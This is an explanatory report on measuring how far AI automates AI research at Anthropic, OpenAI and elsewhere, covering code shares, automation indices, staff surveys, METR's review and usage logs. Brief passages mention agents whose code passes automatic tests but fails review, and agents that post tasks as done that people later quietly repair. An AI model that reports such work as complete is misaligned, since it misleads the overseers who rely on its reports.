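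Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked code through to the release of finished software. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers a year earlier. The developers used autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone. Commits (recorded sets of changes) rose by 180% with all three kinds of tool, while releases rose by 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, more than four times the rise in releases.

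Demirer and colleagues found that agents that work alongside a person, such as Claude Code, raised the number of lines of code by 741%, to 8.4 times the earlier level, which is close to Anthropic's eightfold rise. But the agents raised pull requests by only 65% and releases by 20%. Anthropic's engineers may turn code into results more efficiently than the average GitHub user, and the study did not cover software that companies keep for internal use. Still, given this finding, it is hard to infer much about results from a large rise in lines of code.

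The two studies also differ widely in how much pull requests rose relative to lines of code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI use by April 2026 was associated with about 2.2 times as many lines and 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer. On GitHub, 8.4 times as many lines went with 1.65 times as many pull requests. The rise in lines alone is therefore not enough to work out how many more changes a company's engineers complete.

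Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that follows writing code, such as review and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort at the next stage, which means that extra code is of little use unless people also do more of the later work. Kwa's higher estimate is for a different pair of inputs, but the GitHub results add to the doubt that all of Anthropic's extra code is useful. Demirer and colleagues also found that in four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months after release did not.

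### Comparisons that code share can support

The share of code written by AI is most informative when one company tracks it over time and counts it the same way throughout. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Better tracking alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise, and Redwood Research's estimate for October 2025 falls between the two figures. Google's rise from 25% to 75% is similarly good evidence only if Google counted the same way as its engineers moved from autocomplete to agents. Any such trend also becomes less informative as the share approaches 100%, because a rise from 90% to 95% halves the portion people write but adds only five percentage points.

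Claude probably writes most of the code Anthropic merges, since the flaws that Anthropic describes make its figure too low. Ranking companies would require measuring them all by the same rule. Outsiders can apply such a rule to public code. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise Python functions written by AI and used it to compare countries. Nolan gives their result for the United States as about 29%.

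*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. It found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period studied. The search found none in early 2024, so false alarms are probably rare. The 17% is a minimum because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Public repositories also omit the private code that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI use to train their main models. A company whose tools sign their work would appear to use more AI than a company whose tools don't.

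## Task lists and levels of automation

Code shares leave out everything researchers do besides writing code. A list of all the tasks in AI R&D could cover the rest, and if every company rated the same tasks on the same scale, readers might be able to compare the ratings. Epoch AI published such a list and scale in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI drew on different parts of them in September, and their results don't measure the same thing.

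### Epoch AI's list and scale

People who forecast when AI will automate AI research mostly extrapolate what is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the benchmark tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI objects that these benchmarks miss much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. A full list of the job's tasks would at least show which parts a rising benchmark score covers.

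O\*NET, the American catalogue of occupations that Epoch AI used as its model, is too coarse to distinguish the tasks in AI research. Its closest entry, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", lists 15 tasks. The first is analysing problems to "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI engineer does.

Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Each category is divided into subcategories. The "run" category, for example, has separate subcategories for monitoring runs in progress, keeping large computing clusters healthy and keeping the systems that serve models stable. Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI might automate the parts at very different times. It also divided tasks that call for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale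 up a training recipe, more finely than others because people seem to disagree about them.

Epoch AI then rated how far it thinks current AI automates each task. Anthropic uses the same levels and calls them AL0 to AL5.

| Level | AI's part in the task | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | None | Does everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | Works as before |
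| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

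Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and thinks that others could develop better ones, for instance with companies' internal benchmarks. It also expects that it has missed some tasks and misdescribed others. A deeper problem is that the list describes how people do research. An AI system might never need to write a memo summarising its results if it can pass them to other systems in another way. Epoch AI says that if AI made progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, the list would miss that progress completely. A heavily automated company could then get low ratings on tasks that nobody there does any more.

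Epoch AI suggested several uses for the list, including tracking the fraction of tasks that AI automates, asking researchers how much AI helps with each task, and sorting records of AI use by task. It also hoped that a common vocabulary would make information from different companies more uniform.

### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on 17 September 2026, introduced the R&D Automation Index. The post's other two measures concern how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

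According to 凤凰网, Anthropic sampled Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks in model research and development. It grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail. The finest level has 378 categories, or about one for every 40 sampled tasks. Claude then investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. On this account, Anthropic took the scale for those levels from Epoch AI.

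Anthropic's February and August figures for AL4, the level that made the headlines, come from this judge, which rated no work AL5. In August, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and 26% was at AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that AL5 at Anthropic would require an AI system to find a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement. Epoch AI's wording is looser, since it allows "little or no" human involvement. A company using Epoch AI's wording could report some work at AL5 that Anthropic would put at AL4.

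If Anthropic used task categories from the July sample to rate February's work, the index holds the mix of tasks fixed, which is good for following a trend. But that mix comes from a time when Claude already did a lot of the work. The index would leave out tasks that people had dropped by July and give full weight to tasks they took up only because Claude made them easy.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's view that other AI companies could publish comparable measurements regularly. Every large developer could repeat the procedure, since each has internal messages to sample and a model that can rate them. But the resulting figures might not be comparable, because each company would sample its own documents, draw up its own categories and probably use its own model as the judge.

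Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It calls the index a prototype and, according to Business Today, says that companies have no standard method in common and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk. It also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor the index.

### OpenAI sorted tokens instead

OpenAI had used Epoch AI's list eleven days earlier, in its September report, to break down its researchers' coding-agent token use by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, most notably technical help and the monitoring of runs.

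These results show how the agents' output divides among kinds of work, while Anthropic's index shows how much of the work AI does, and neither can be calculated from the other. If 2% of OpenAI's agent tokens were used for deciding what to study, agents might be making nearly all of those decisions or almost none, because the figure doesn't cover what people did. The very small share used for high-level planning is particularly hard to interpret. A research plan can fit on a page, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines, so planning would use few tokens even if agents did all of it.

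OpenAI's November report comes closer to rating automation because it gives the rate at which agents succeed on their own at different kinds of task. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models. iXBT adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

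But these rates cover only the tasks that researchers handed to agents. Agents could succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks they are given while people still do most of the monitoring themselves, in which case most of that work would score low on Anthropic's index.

The spread between tasks also shows that six categories are too few for comparing companies. Monitoring and launching training runs both seem to belong under "run". At OpenAI's rates, a company that gives its agents four monitoring tasks for every launching task would average 70% on "run". A company with equally good agents and the opposite mix would average 44%.

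### How much each task counts

Even if both companies rated all their work on the same scale, they would have to decide how much each task counts. A company might do just two tasks in a week, each leaving one record. In the first, an agent led the monitoring of a training run (AL4) and wrote 9 million tokens. In the second, an agent helped a researcher decide which experiment to scale up (AL2) and wrote 1 million tokens.

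| Weight | Monitoring (AL4) | Deciding (AL2) | Share of work at AL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Agent tokens | 9 million | 1 million | 90% |
| Hours the work would take without AI | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Hours people spend on it now | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The ratings are the same in every row, but the share at AL4 ranges from 10% to 90%. If one company weighted by records and another by tokens, the second would seem far more automated even if the two companies were identical.

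Weighting tasks by tokens raises the share because agents produce more tokens where they do more of the work. A task people do without AI uses no tokens, so it drops out of the calculation. Weighting by the hours people spend now lowers the share, because a task counts for less the more completely AI takes it over. Weighting by the hours the work would take without AI avoids both problems, but someone has to estimate those hours, which is hard for work that nobody would do without AI.

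Weighting by records makes the result depend on how people keep records. If the monitoring had produced four Slack threads and the company counted each as a task, the share by records would rise from 50% to 80%. Giving every task on Epoch AI's list the same weight would avoid this, but it would give extra weight to work that needs research taste, because Epoch AI divided that work more finely. If AI is worse at that work, the share at AL4 would be lower.

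Mint and 凤凰网 both describe the 26% as a share of Anthropic's AI R&D work, without saying how much weight each task gets. Giving each task the same weight at every company, as in direct standardisation, would solve this problem for companies that use the same task categories. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would first require matching Anthropic's 542 categories to Epoch AI's sixty or so tasks.

### Raters can disagree about the level

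Because so much of Anthropic's work is at AL3, the 26% depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between AL3 and AL4. If a more lenient judge moved a quarter of the AL3 work up to AL4, the AL4 share would rise from 26% to about 42%. If a stricter judge moved a quarter of the AL4 work down to AL3, the share would fall to about 20%. Two companies with equally automated research could report AL4 shares that far apart just because their judges differ. The share at AL3 or above would stay over 90% in both cases, so it is safer to compare.

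The definitions leave room for such differences. At AL4 a person may correct the agent's course, and at AL3 a person directs it closely, but the scale has no threshold for how many corrections count as close direction. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. One judge could rate all of these AL4 because the agent did most of the work, while another could rate many of them AL3 because a person kept stepping in.

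Task size also matters, because a company that divides the same work into smaller tasks could report more automation. Suppose a researcher wants a better filter for training data. An agent finds examples of bad data, writes the filter and tests it, and after each step she decides what the agent should do next. Counted as one task, this looks like AL3, because she makes the decisions and joins the pieces, but if it is counted as three tasks, each looks like AL4.

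The level also depends on a company's rules. The same model would get a lower rating at a company that requires a person to approve each step than at one that lets agents run until they finish. This makes the index a reasonable measure of how much people still direct the research, but a poor measure of how capable the model is. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down.

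Disagreement between raters also affects figures that look more objective than automation levels. OpenAI sorts its success rates by how long a task would take a person, as estimated by its classifier. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Google DeepMind has published a very similar chart. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. If Google's estimates of task length are a little over half what OpenAI's would be for the same tasks, that alone would explain the gap.

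### Claude rates Claude's own work

A Claude model judging Claude's work is more likely to err by taking the records at face value than by favoring Claude. TechRadar notes that at OpenAI, tasks that agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. If an agent posts that a job is done and a researcher spends the afternoon repairing it without recording the fix, a judge that reads the post could rate the job AL4. Using a separate model as the judge helps if the first one made a careless mistake, but two Claude models may misread the same record in the same way.

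Changing the model that acts as judge can also distort the trend. A new judge may distinguish AL3 from AL4 differently, so a company that switches should re-rate some of the old records. Naam points out that OpenAI's November report updated the methodology of its September report, so figures from the two aren't necessarily comparable.

These doubts do little to weaken the main finding about Anthropic's trend. If the same judge rated both months, the rise from under 1% to 26% could be false only if the judge missed a great deal of AL4 work in February or wrongly rated about a quarter of all work as AL4 in August. The exact size of the rise is less certain. If a lot of work was already close to AL4 in February, a modest gain in Claude's independence could have moved much of it to AL4 at once.

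### Work that leaves no record

A judge can only rate work that appears in the records. Researchers also talk in corridors and think on the way home, and they probably do most of this work without AI. If a fifth of all the work at Anthropic left no record and people did all of it, the share at AL4 would be 21% instead of 26%.

Agents can also do work that nobody writes about. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. The platform presumably logs what they do, but a sample of Slack messages and documents may contain little of it. If the missing fifth were all agent work at AL4, the true share would be 41%. So we can't tell whether the 26% is too high or too low without knowing who does the unrecorded work.

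OpenAI's method has a different limitation. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, because the tools change quickly. A company where staff talk a lot and write little would look more automated under Anthropic's method, but its token shares under OpenAI's method would hardly change.

### What agreement checks would show

The standard way to test ratings is to have a second rater judge the same tasks without seeing the first rater's answers. The share of tasks on which they agree can be misleading, because two raters who each put most work at AL3 will often agree by luck. Statisticians therefore use Cohen's kappa:

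$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of tasks on which the raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each level. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If a company's judge rated 100 tasks roughly as Anthropic's did, it would put 26 at AL4, 64 at AL3 and 10 lower. A second rater might agree on 80 of them, but move ten from AL3 to AL4 and ten from AL4 to AL3. It would also put 26% at AL4. The two would agree on 49% of tasks by chance, so kappa would be 0.61. A third rater might also agree with the judge on 80 tasks, but move the other 20 from AL3 to AL4. Its kappa would be higher, at 0.66, even though it would put 46% of tasks at AL4.

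So the rater that disagrees badly with the judge about the headline figure has the higher kappa. Comparisons between companies depend most on whether the disagreements point in one direction, because errors in both directions largely cancel out in the total. A company should therefore publish the full table of how each pair of raters classified the tasks.

Different second raters would test different things. Running the same judge twice shows only how much its ratings vary at random. Asking the researchers who did the work would show whether the judge misses corrections that nobody wrote down, though researchers may have their own reasons to overstate or understate AI's part. Using another company's model could show whether a judge favours its maker. The best way to compare two companies would be to have each company's model rate samples of work from both. If both models put the same company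 ahead, the ranking doesn't depend on which one is the judge, but if each puts its own maker ahead, the ratings can't show which company is ahead.

Rival companies are unlikely to show each other their internal messages, so an outside body would probably have to run such a test. That body might not be able to publish much of what it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

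Even perfect agreement among raters would not prove the ratings are right. If researchers fix an agent's work without mentioning it on Slack, every rater who reads only Slack will rate that work too high. To verify the ratings, someone would have to watch people and agents carry out a sample of the tasks and compare the ratings with what happened.

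## Surveys of research staff

A company can ask its researchers how much AI helps them. They know about much of the work that never reaches Slack, such as corridor conversations and unrecorded repairs. A survey also takes far less effort than watching people work, and Chan and colleagues include one among their proposed metrics. But to answer, a researcher has to imagine the same month without AI and estimate the difference. METR acknowledges that such answers are hard to interpret and may be biased, but is optimistic that carefully chosen questions can help.

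### Different questions, different numbers

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings of "four times as productive". It could mean that the company would do just as well without AI if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. It could mean that the company would do just as well without AI if it had four times as many similar employees, which is a much weaker claim because four people can rarely finish one person's job in a quarter of the time. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI did most of the work, which is hard to convert into a speedup.

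METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, and measured how much the wording of its questions affected the answers. It asked one question about speed, meaning how much longer respondents' tasks would have taken without AI, and three about value, meaning work that they, their team or their managers would find valuable. For instance, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

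The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise do. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI sped up nothing else, her week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without it, even if the website added almost nothing to her research.

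METR was more surprised that answers to the value questions were inconsistent. Someone who says they would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half its value in one month without AI, but the two answers differed noticeably. METR still recommends asking about value, which it considers closer to what matters for AI R&D, though it admits people find value harder to think about than time.

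Some of the answers were probably too high. Seven respondents answered 10x or higher on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public results of two of these respondents' work, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This is consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value.

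Estimates that cover only tasks people do with AI can be even larger. METR (2026) used transcripts of coding sessions to estimate that AI made such tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast for seven of its technical staff. It describes this as a rough upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

### Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic has asked its staff about different quantities at different times. In its *Claude at Work Survey*, which appears to be the questionnaire for its 2025 study *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (132 people, according to METR), staff chose from bands such as "20-40% more done in the same time". The lowest band was "I get less done than before", so respondents compared themselves with their own past, and "before" could mean last month to one person and two years ago to another.

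The 2026 surveys concerned two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Mythos Preview.

| Model | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Their gain in productivity | Median 2x, mean about 2.5x |
| Opus 4.6 | The same 16 | Whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | Five gave it at least an even chance at first; none did after follow-up, though one never answered directly |
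| Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Their output compared with no AI at all | Median about 4x |
| Mythos Preview | 18 staff | Whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher | One thought it already could; four saw a 50% chance with three months of work on the surrounding software |

The choice of average matters in a sample this small. The 16 estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from gains of 30% to 700%. Leaving out one answer of 700% would cut the mean from 152% to about 115%. A company that published the mean would therefore look more productive than one that published the median, even if their staff gave identical answers.

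The rise from 2x with Opus 4.6 to 4x with Mythos Preview may not mean that the benefit doubled, because a different and much larger group answered the later poll, and the wording may have changed too. Anthropic says that respondents estimated their output "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", which should exclude projects like the academic's website. But Anthropic suspects that many respondents didn't think carefully about such subtleties, which is one reason it expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, and those tasks would include projects like the website.

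If Anthropic's staff were thinking about speed, their 4x is a third higher than the 3x in METR's survey. If they were thinking about value, it is at least twice as high as that survey's answers about value.

The 4x figure first appeared in the system card (a technical report that accompanies a model) for Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research objected that Anthropic hadn't explained what it meant. Anthropic estimated there that doubling the pace of its overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research doubts this if 4x means that AI helps as much as having staff work four times as fast. In its rough model, progress from research grows with labour to the power of 0.55, so a fourfold gain in labour makes research progress about 2.15 times as fast. Research accounts for two thirds of AI progress in this model and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress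 becomes 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour gain of about 5.3x.

So either Anthropic uses a very different model of how research turns into progress, or its staff's 4x means something weaker than working four times as fast. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that AI makes the staff only about 1.55 times as fast. It thinks well-informed Anthropic staff would also put this figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

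### METR's review of the survey on replacing a researcher

The question about replacing an entry-level researcher mattered most to Anthropic's safety decisions. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show that it was below the threshold, so the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

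METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises both the survey and the argument built on it. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would therefore give the same answer as one who put it at 45%, and even 16 such answers couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

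METR also doubts that staff can accurately judge how AI affects their work, given its own experiments with developers. It especially doubts that staff who have used a model only briefly can predict what it could do with better supporting software. METR considers both this problem and the coarse answer options significant.

METR considers the small sample, the wording and the follow-up to be lesser problems. The survey's title named the risk level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and one table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Both could nudge staff towards rating the model as less capable. Anthropic then messaged only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, this follow-up could lower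 the final number of higher-risk answers, because nobody asked the other 11 people whether they had misread the question.

METR also raised two problems with the argument that better survey answers wouldn't have fixed. AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, which METR thought was probably right but needed an explicit argument.

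METR concluded that the evidence in the original Risk Report was inadequate, and on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, months after the model's release, there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

The review led to a correction. One of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR then wrote a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to fix this and to make clear that the question assumed only "modest" improvements to the supporting software. The second version drops these two objections but reaches the same verdict. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it,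 and it redacted nothing. METR hopes that in future companies will be able to redact parts of a review but not veto it.

Anthropic didn't follow up on the survey about Mythos Preview, though it suspected that doing so would again have lowered the numbers. Comparing the two results is therefore misleading. In the final counts, the number of staff who gave the model at least an even chance of replacing a researcher rose from zero for Opus 4.6 to as many as five for Mythos Preview. In the first answers, the number hardly changed, from five of 16 to at most five of 18. Two companies' results could differ for the same reason if only one of them questioned its staff about surprising answers.

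A question about whether AI could replace a researcher also covers many abilities at once. Anthropic later published a longer staff survey about Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that most respondents didn't expect the model to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher. They were almost evenly divided on whether it would manage ambiguous week-long tasks, but thought it would probably manage well-defined ones. A company that asked only about well-defined tasks could report much more confidence in its AI.

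### Why the same question may not be enough

Even if OpenAI asked its own staff Anthropic's question about output word for word, staff at the two companies would have different tasks in mind and might compare their output with different baselines. Employees who joined either company in 2021 could remember working without AI, but recent graduates would have to guess what that was like. The two companies' staff might also differ in how they tend to rate their employer's product.

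The results would also depend on who chose to answer. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers gain 4x from AI and the other 60 gain 1.5x. The true median is 1.5x. If half of the first group answer but only a fifth of the second, there are 20 answers of 4x and 12 of 1.5x, so the median answer is 4x. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded, though METR's own staff and their contacts were much more willing to. A Slack poll could attract the most enthusiastic users.

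METR and Redwood Research both want companies to rely more on people who have thought about how much AI speeds up research. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers how much their colleagues have gained. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand the different definitions of speedup than a representative sample. This could make each company's figure more accurate, but two companies' figures would be comparable only if both chose their experts in the same way. Redwood Research would therefore like an outside party to run standardised surveys at several companies, and METR has also proposed repeating its survey inside the major AI companies.

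### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to adjust for differences in how people use a rating scale. Each vignette briefly describes an invented person, whom respondents rate on the same question they answer about themselves. Because everyone rates the same invented people, differences in those ratings show who uses the scale more generously.

For AI companies, one vignette might describe Ana, who uses AI to write code and now finishes four experiments in the time three used to take. Another might describe Ben, who used to manage one project and now has agents running three at once, but spends a day a week correcting their mistakes. Staff at two hypothetical companies estimate how many times as much valuable work AI lets Ana and Ben each produce, then make the same estimate for themselves.

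| Average rating | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2x | 1.5x |
| Ben | 5x | 3x |
| Respondents themselves | 4x | 2.75x |

A seems to be ahead, at 4x against 2.75x. But A's staff also give higher ratings to Ana and Ben, who are the same at both companies. The gap between Ana and Ben is 3 on A's scale and 1.5 on B's, so we can convert B's rating of itself to A's scale:

$$2 + \frac{2.75 - 1.5}{3 - 1.5} \times (5 - 2) = 4.5$$

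B is now ahead, at 4.5x to A's 4x. Two vignettes are enough to correct for differences between the companies in both *a* and *b* in the earlier equation for reported speedups. But they don't show that A's scale is right, so both figures and the ratio between them may be wrong.

The conversion assumes that staff at each company space the points on the scale evenly between Ana and Ben. Without this assumption, we know only that staff at both companies place themselves between Ana and Ben, not which company is ahead. Adding vignettes between these two would narrow the range.

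Staff at both companies must also understand the vignettes in the same way. An experiment might take an afternoon at A and a month at B, so Ana's extra experiment would mean different things to staff at the two companies. It would be a warning sign if many people at one company ranked Ana above Ben, but staff who agreed on the order might still picture different gains.

Finally, people must rate themselves by the same standard as they rate Ana and Ben. This assumption is doubtful for staff who are enthusiastic about their employer's product. If A's staff added 1 to their own gains but not to Ana's or Ben's, their 4x should be 3x, and the vignettes wouldn't reveal the error. Staff might rate Ana with the same enthusiasm if she used their employer's model, but then staff at the two companies would be rating different vignettes.

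Respondents can also misjudge their own productivity. The vignettes state how much Ana and Ben get done, but respondents have to estimate their own output, and in METR's early-2025 trial developers were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time. Two companies whose staff use the scale in the same way could still report different gains because one group is worse at judging how long its work takes.

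## Usage logs and randomised trials

Tools write usage logs as people work, so the logs don't rely on anyone's judgement of their own productivity. They are good records of activity, such as how long agents ran and how many experiments researchers launched, but they can't show what researchers would have done in the same month without AI. A randomised trial provides a comparison by choosing at random which people, or which tasks, go without AI.

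### What logs record

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that use of Codex, its coding agent, rose over the same period, but that its computing power also grew significantly. Suppose a researcher ran 10 experiments in January and 15 in August. The log could be accurate, but if the extra computing power alone would have let her run 14, AI would account for only one of the five additional experiments.

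Logs that don't record agent use can also be informative. OpenAI found that posts had declined in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams also saw fewer people at the sessions they hold to help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions, so agents probably answer many of them now, but these records don't measure how much time researchers save.

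Whether AI seems to help can depend on which log researchers use. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports an analysis by two Harvard researchers, Chen and Stratton, of records from more than 700 software companies. After companies introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which staff closed tasks in their project trackers didn't change significantly. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a similar pattern among 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains.

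Usage logs also change when a company changes its tools. The company that He and colleagues studied had logs from Cursor, a code editor with AI features, until it dropped Cursor in February 2026. Its logs from Claude Code began in July 2025. Neither set recorded which model a developer was using, so it is hard to separate the effect of better models from that of using them more.

### OpenAI's success rates

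To measure results as well as activity, OpenAI uses what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that judges whether other agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July 2026. People still intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

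OpenAI leaves tasks with an uncertain outcome out of its success rate. Suppose agents at some company attempt 100 tasks of this length, and 30 succeed, 30 fail and 40 have an unclear outcome. Under OpenAI's rule, the success rate is 30/60, or 50%. A company that counted unclear outcomes as failures would report 30%, and one that assumed success unless somebody complained would report 70%. If people intervened in 16 of the 30 successes, a company that left out the unclear cases and counted only unaided successes would report 14/60, or 23%.

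Unclear outcomes probably aren't a random sample of all outcomes. It's easier to find out whether an agent fixed a crash than whether it drew the right conclusion from an experiment. If agents are also better at fixing crashes, leaving out the unclear cases raises the measured success rate, and the effect is largest at companies whose research is hardest to check.

Estimates of difficulty matter just as much. Suppose agents at two companies succeed at 60% of tasks that take a person three hours and 30% of tasks that take six. Company A estimates these times correctly and reports a 30% success rate for tasks of four to eight hours. Company B's estimates are 50% too high, so it puts the three-hour tasks at 4.5 hours and the six-hour tasks at nine. It reports a 60% success rate for tasks of four to eight hours, though its agents are no better. To check its estimates, a company would have to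 time people doing a sample of the tasks without AI.

OpenAI also drops any point on its chart that is based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Under that rule, a company with 40 researchers couldn't publish any points.

Success rates also depend on what counts as success. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI agent that attempted a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review. Two companies could therefore get very different rates from the same agent if one counts all code that passes the tests and the other counts only code that a colleague would merge.

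The speedup from an agent depends on how long researchers spend handing over tasks and checking results, so even a perfectly measured success rate isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose a researcher spends one hour handing a six-hour task to an agent and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time, she spends 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours on average, a speedup of about 1.2. If handing over and checking takes three hours, she spends 6.9 hours on average, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

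### METR's trial in 2025

Early trials of AI coding tools used one fixed task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, took 55.8% less time than those without it, a speedup of about 2.3. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes this result as a 55.8% increase in productivity, which readers would take to mean a speedup of about 1.6.

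In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of what the models were trained on. In their own trial at METR, 16 experienced developers worked on large open-source codebases that they had contributed to for five years on average.

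Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes reviewers asked for. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

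Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, a speedup factor of 0.84. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

Defining the tasks before the coin flip was important because developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. Someone who counted lines would have concluded that AI made them more productive, even though the tasks took longer.

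The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took. This gives some support to sorting tasks by estimated human time, as OpenAI does, though its classifier may be a worse judge than people who know the code.

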